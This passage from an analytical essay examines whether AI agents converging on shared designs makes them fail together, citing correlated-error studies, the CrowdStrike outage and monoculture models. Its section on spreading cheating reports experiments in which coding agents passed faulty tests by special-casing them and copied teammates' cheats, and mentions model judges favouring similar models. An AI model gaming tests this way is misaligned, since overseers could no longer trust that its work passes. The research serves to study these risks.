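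These cases support a weaker form of premise 1, in which access depends on who runs an agent and whether it has permission. Under this form, a perfectly legible agent from an unknown programmer may be kept out while an opaque one from an approved company gets in. None of the three companies turned an agent away because the company couldn't predict what it would do. Amazon also has a commercial reason to keep out rival shopping assistants, because it has its own.

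Knowing the operator is still useful, because it gives a merchant somebody to complain about or sue and makes a record of past conduct harder to escape. Human traders rely on both as substitutes for inspection. If these substitutes work well enough for agents, there will be less demand for proofs about what agents do.

### Whether registration favours large vendors

Critics of Cloudflare's scheme objected in 2025 that the web shouldn't need a gatekeeper and that a company handling so much traffic could end up deciding which agents may use the web. A large vendor can easily assign someone to apply for approval and answer questions, but a hobbyist with a better agent may not bother. Reviewers also have the same reason as the inspector in the cost model to start with the operators they see most often.

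Cloudflare replies that Web Bot Auth is an open standard, that operators can publish keys without its permission, and that website owners decide whom to admit. In October 2025 it proposed a format in which anyone could publish a list of trusted agents, so websites wouldn't have to use Cloudflare's own. These points answer the objection to the protocol better than the objection to the lists, because a small shop is unlikely to compare several lists and will probably keep its provider's default.

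Cloudflare has also proposed anonymous credentials, which would let a website limit how many requests an agent makes without learning who runs the agent. Small operators could use these without becoming well known first. They would suit an agent that only reads a page, but a merchant about to ship a laptop will usually want to know whom to hold responsible if the payment fails.

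## Whether shared designs make agents fail together

Verification favours common designs because inspectors can reuse one analysis across many encounters. A market of CliqueBots would end up with a single program. A uniform population can be just as reliable on average as a varied one, but the two differ in how many agents fail at the same time.

Suppose every design has a 2% chance of containing a hidden flaw that disables all the agents running it. If every agent runs the same design, there is a 2% chance that they all fail. If the agents divide equally among ten designs with independent flaws, the expected loss is still 2% of agents. But the chance that at least half of them fail is less than one in a million, because at least five designs would have to be flawed.

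| | One design | Ten independent designs | Ten designs with a shared component |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected share of agents lost | 2% | 2% | 2% |
| Chance that any agents fail | 2% | 18% | 11% |
| Chance that half or more fail | 2% | 0.00007% | 1% |

Varied designs make failures more frequent but much smaller. This helps only if losing every agent at once is more than ten times as bad as losing a tenth of them. It often will be, because buyers can turn to other sellers only if some agents still work.

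The last column assumes that half of each design's risk comes from something all ten share, such as a language model, a payment library or a certifier. That makes a failure of half the population more than ten thousand times as likely as it would be with independent designs. Even a shared component responsible for a twentieth of the risk would make such a failure over a thousand times as likely, so the number of brands in a market is a poor measure of its safety.

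*Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) models how much money a company needs to hold against its agents' losses. A company with one agent needs $2,245. With 256 independent agents, it needs only $153 per agent, because large losses rarely coincide, but if all 256 share a base model, it needs $782 per agent.

### The CrowdStrike outage

The security company CrowdStrike makes Falcon, a program that watches computers for signs of attack. Customers trust it enough to let it run in the core of Windows, where an error can stop the whole machine. On 19 July 2024 CrowdStrike sent out a data file that required Falcon to compare 21 values, but the program supplied only 20. Falcon tried to read the missing value, and Windows crashed.

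CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes. By then about 8.5 million computers had crashed, according to Microsoft, and staff had to repair many of them by hand. The crashed computers were less than 1% of all Windows machines, but they included computers at airlines, hospitals and banks. These organizations shared little apart from Windows and Falcon, but the differences between their other systems didn't protect them.

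Microsoft had certified the part of Falcon that runs in the core of Windows, but the certificate didn't cover the data files that CrowdStrike sent to it several times a day. CrowdStrike's checking software approved the faulty file because it, too, was written as if Falcon would supply 21 values. A partner that verifies an agent's program but not the data and instructions the program receives could miss a similar fault.

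### Whether language models make the same mistakes

Models from different companies often make the same mistakes, so using several of them protects agents less than it would if the models failed independently. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both missed a multiple-choice question. Across 71 models and 14,042 questions with four options, pairs agreed 60% of the time on average, compared with a third if they had chosen at random among the wrong answers. Across 349 models and 12,032 questions, most with ten options, they agreed 42% of the time, against 13% by chance. Models from the same company or with the same architecture agreed more often, but so did accurate models that shared neither.

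The comparison with chance overstates the problem somewhat, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others, to people as well as to models. Kim and colleagues also simulated hiring. Each of 20 firms used a randomly chosen language model to rank applicants and interviewed the top quarter. If the rankings had been independent, 0.3% of applicants would have received no interviews. In the simulation about 20% received none, though some of them were presumably unsuitable for the job.

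Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured how similar models are after adjusting for their accuracy. Two independent models that are each right 90% of the time will both be right on 81% of questions and both wrong on 1%, so their results match on 82% of questions by chance. Two equally accurate models that match on 91% are halfway between chance and perfect agreement, so they score 0.5. The full measure also accounts for which wrong answers the models favour and how confident they are. Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with others in its group from different developers. More accurate models made more similar mistakes.

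Goel and colleagues also had nine models judge other models' answers without seeing the correct ones. The judges gave higher marks to models that resembled them, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy. For example, Qwen2.5-72B accepted 71% of the answers from its smaller relative Qwen2.5-7B and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, although Llama scored higher on a multiple-choice version of the test (51% to 41%). An agent that inspects others like itself may therefore approve the mistakes it would have made.

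Comparing models in pairs can also hide the risk that all of them fail at once. Suppose three designs each fail half the time and any two fail together a quarter of the time, just as chance would predict. The chance that all three fail together could still be anything from zero, if they fail only in pairs, to a quarter, if they fail either singly or all together. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, found 17 of 330 competition maths problems that all 67 models tested, from 21 providers, got wrong. That is 5.2%, against the 2.3% that Chen predicted from the pairwise correlations. With only 17 cases, the true rate could be from 3% to 8%, and any mistakes in the answer key would inflate the measured rate.

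Begin, Gho and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets*, converted correlations between agents' errors into an effective number of independent agents. *N* agents whose errors have an average correlation of ρ are equivalent to *N* / (1 + (*N* − 1)ρ) independent ones. Ten copies of a small Llama model had a correlation of 0.70, making them equivalent to about 1.4 independent agents. Adding more copies hardly helps, because the effective number never rises above 1/ρ. Across four families of small models the correlation was 0.40, so even an unlimited number of agents would be equivalent to at most 2.5 independent ones. The questions targeted common misconceptions, which may have made the errors look more alike than usual.

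Other studies found correlations over a wide range, although they used different tasks and so aren't strictly comparable.

| Whose errors | Correlation | Source |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini as forecasters | 0.77 | *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) |
| Human forecasters | 0.1 to 0.3 | Earlier research cited in the same paper |
| Leading models from different providers, as judges | 0.42 | *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) |
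| A leading model and a downloadable one, as judges | 0.07 | The same study |

*Agreement Overstates Evidence* also found a correlation of 0.40 among judges from Google's Gemini family, so choosing leading models from different companies did not make the judges more independent. Pairing a leading model with a weaker one did increase independence. A buyer's agent seeking a second opinion on a seller might therefore do better to ask a weaker model rather than another leading one, provided the weaker model can follow what it is checking.

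Similar writing is weaker evidence of shared failure. *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) collected 50 answers from each of 25 leading models to each of 100 open-ended requests, such as one for a metaphor about time, and scored pairs of answers by similarity of meaning. Pairs from different models averaged between 0.71 and 0.82, while random pairs scored between 0.1 and 0.2.

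But Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) point out in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* that the random pairs mostly answered different requests. Two answers to the same request already score about 0.7 when they express different ideas, for instance when one calls time a river and the other calls it a thief. An effect remains, since Jiang and colleagues' pairs scored above 0.8 two to three times as often as same-request pairs with different ideas. Jiang and colleagues didn't collect answers from people, who also often call time a river. But Kim and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Wenger and Kenett in which models' answers to creative tasks resembled each other much more than people's did, though agents that give similar creative answers don't necessarily share dangerous flaws.

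### A better algorithm that leaves everyone worse off

Uniformity can do harm even if nothing fails. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) studied two firms that each hire one applicant, in random order. Each firm can rank the applicants itself or use an algorithm that is more accurate but gives both firms the same ranking. They proved that, under fairly general conditions, both firms can be right to choose the algorithm even though both would do better if neither used it.

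An example with laptops shows how this happens. Agents for two buyers each want one of three laptops, one of which is broken. They choose in random order, and a working laptop is worth 1 unit. An agent's own inspection ranks the broken laptop first 20% of the time, second 40% and last 40%. A ranking service never ranks the broken laptop first, but ranks it second 55% of the time and last 45%. The table gives the average payoff to the agent in the row.

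| | Other agent inspects for itself | Other agent uses the service |
|---|---|---|
| **Inspects for itself** | 0.74 | 0.70 |
| **Uses the service** | 0.89 | 0.725 |

Each agent does better by using the service, whatever the other does, so both use it and earn 0.725 on average, less than the 0.74 they would earn if neither used it. The agent that chooses first always gets a working laptop. The other takes the next laptop on the same list, which is broken 55% of the time. A fresh inspection would have given the second agent an independent chance to notice the fault.

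The losses are often small. In one of Kleinberg and Raghavan's examples, three firms each earn 0.551 instead of 0.552, and in another the total falls by about 4%. The effect disappears under one standard model of ranking errors, and a much more accurate algorithm is still worth sharing. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) bounds the loss in a related hiring market and concludes that monoculture doesn't seem to pose a grave risk to welfare there.

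The incentive is similar when agents choose whom to verify. In the earlier cost model, a lone inspector gains 18,000 units in a market with one design and 9,000 with ten equally common ones. Each inspector therefore prefers a single design, even though its failure would harm everyone.

### Cheating that spreads from agent to agent

In the CrowdStrike outage, computers failed because they had received the same faulty file, regardless of whether they were in contact with each other. Failures can also spread by contagion, when one agent's behaviour changes another's. Separating agents can stop contagion, but it doesn't remove a flaw they already share.

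*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments on the spread of reward hacking, with 20,111 agents. Each agent received a programming problem with a faulty test that no correct solution could pass. The instructions forbade tricks such as writing code that detects the test and returns the answer needed to pass. An honest agent could either submit correct code and fail the test or report the fault.

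When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams that shared a record of everyone's submissions, 94% of agents who saw a teammate's accepted cheat went on to cheat, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. When an AI reviewer rejected nearly every cheat, 34% of the agents who saw one in the record still cheated.

Vaid then built 12 networks of 256 agents, each of which could see the code of six neighbours. One planted agent cheated in every round and 64 planted agents were always honest. On the first problem, the share of the other agents that cheated rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds. Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. When the honest agents posted warnings about the faulty test, the final share of cheaters was only 12%.

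The team experiments are better evidence of contagion than the network figures, because some of them changed only what the record showed and kept the model, problems and rules the same. The network figures may also reflect a shared tendency to cheat on a particular problem. Some agents cheated before any neighbour had, and on a second problem all 3,055 agents followed the rule.

Vaid doesn't compare uniform populations with mixed ones, since every network ran copies of a single model. But the models differed in how readily they copied cheats. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. Suppose each cheater leads 30% of its six neighbours to cheat, or 1.8 agents on average. If half the agents run a design that never copies cheats, the average falls to 0.9 and the cheating dies out. If that half instead run a different design that is just as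 likely to copy cheats, the average stays at 1.8.

Experiments have had mixed results on whether using different models in a team keeps its agents varied. Ganesh, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Homogenization in Multi-Agent Systems*, found that agents working together on coding, hiring and peer review became more alike even when the teams mixed models. *Diversity Collapse in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) found that mixing models did restore variety when some team members had authority over others, but that test covered only five topics.

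Outside the laboratory, contagion and common causes are hard to separate. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* describes a swarm of agents that picked up ways to cheat from a message board. The agents probably wouldn't have found the board unless they were already looking for ways to cheat, so they may have been unusually receptive.

Inspection might spread bad behaviour, because an agent that reads its partner's code also learns its tricks. The agents in Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner's program games sometimes copied logic from the opponents they studied. A proof checker that only accepts or rejects a program wouldn't have this problem.

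### Whether more scrutiny makes up for uniformity

Defenders of common designs can reply that more people examine them. Suppose the extra scrutiny reduces the risk of a flaw in a single design from 2% to 0.2%. The expected loss is then a tenth of what it would be with ten ordinary designs. The chance of losing at least half the agents is still thousands of times higher than with ten independent designs, but it is a fifth of the chance with the ten designs in the earlier table that share a component. One well-examined design can therefore be safer than ten that are largely alike. The comparison with designs that share a component may be the more realistic one, because language models often share mistakes.

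The reply is weaker if the inspecting agents resemble the agents they inspect. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) argues that a model tends to miss the same flaws whether it is writing software, reviewing it or attacking it as a test. If so, a thousand inspections by copies of one model may reveal little more than the first.

Shared designs are also quicker to repair, since one correction can reach every agent. But the system that distributes repairs can distribute faults just as quickly, as it did at CrowdStrike. The company has since released such updates in stages, so that a fault appears on some machines before it reaches the rest. This creates a little temporary variety, although partners then have to deal with two versions at once.

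Variety has its own risks, because each additional design needs checking and has to work with all the others. Ten designs form 45 pairs, and agents from any pair might misunderstand each other's messages or contracts. If agents meet at random, though, each pair accounts for only 2% of encounters, so these failures would tend to be numerous but small.

As a compromise, agents could share only the short program for carrying out contracts and let the rest of their designs vary. The shared program could still fail in every agent at once, so partners would need a proof that covers every input it might receive, including updates.

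### Whether rivals and attackers restore variety

A very common design may also give other agents a reason to specialize against it. Millidge points out that plankton compete fiercely, yet no single type has taken over the oceans. This is partly because of frequency-dependent selection, in which a type does worse as it becomes more common. When one species spreads, others gain by specializing against it, which gives rarer types room to grow.

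Attackers could have this effect on AI agents. Suppose finding a flaw in a design takes 1,000 units of work and exploiting it yields 2 units from each agent that runs the design. The attack is then worthwhile only if more than 500 agents run the design, which is a 5% share in a market of 10,000. That is close to the 5.3% share at which a lone inspector found a design worth analysing, so attackers would study the same designs that inspectors trust. A legible design also makes the attackers' work easier, except where a proof has ruled out the flaws they are looking for.

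Rivals may also choose to differ from each other. Kleinberg and Raghavan let five firms hire in a fixed order, using either their own judgement or an algorithm that was only slightly more accurate than people. Only the first firm used the algorithm. The others did better with their own judgement because the first firm had already hired the algorithm's top choice. Language models might be bad at choosing differently from their rivals. *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) found that they were much better than people at choosing the same option as each other, but far worse at choosing different ones.

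Selection against common designs may also come too late, because it works through the losses that variety is meant to prevent. An attacker with a reliable exploit can hit every copy of a design in an afternoon, before any rival has time to grow. Even a major failure may not drive customers away. In November 2024, four months after its outage, CrowdStrike reported a gross retention rate of 97%, meaning it had kept nearly all its subscription revenue, though it had offered customers extra products and flexible terms.

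### Where the uniformity comes from

None of this research attributes uniformity to legibility. Kim and colleagues link shared errors to accuracy, size, company and architecture. Jiang and colleagues suggest that developers may use similar training data or train on text written by other models, but they do not establish the cause. The firms in Kleinberg and Raghavan's model adopt the algorithm because it is accurate, and Falcon's customers presumably wanted protection from attacks.

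Begin and colleagues come closest to identifying a cause. They compared models before and after preference optimization, which trains a model to give answers that human or automated raters prefer. The correlation between agents' errors rose from 0.56 to 0.80 in an 8-billion-parameter model and from 0.47 to 0.75 in a 70-billion-parameter model. Raters may well prefer answers that are easy to follow, but such answers don't necessarily let an agent's partners verify what it will do.

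A monoculture could therefore develop even if agents never inspected each other. If it did, selection for legibility would remove less variety, because many of the designs it eliminated would have shared the survivors' flaws.
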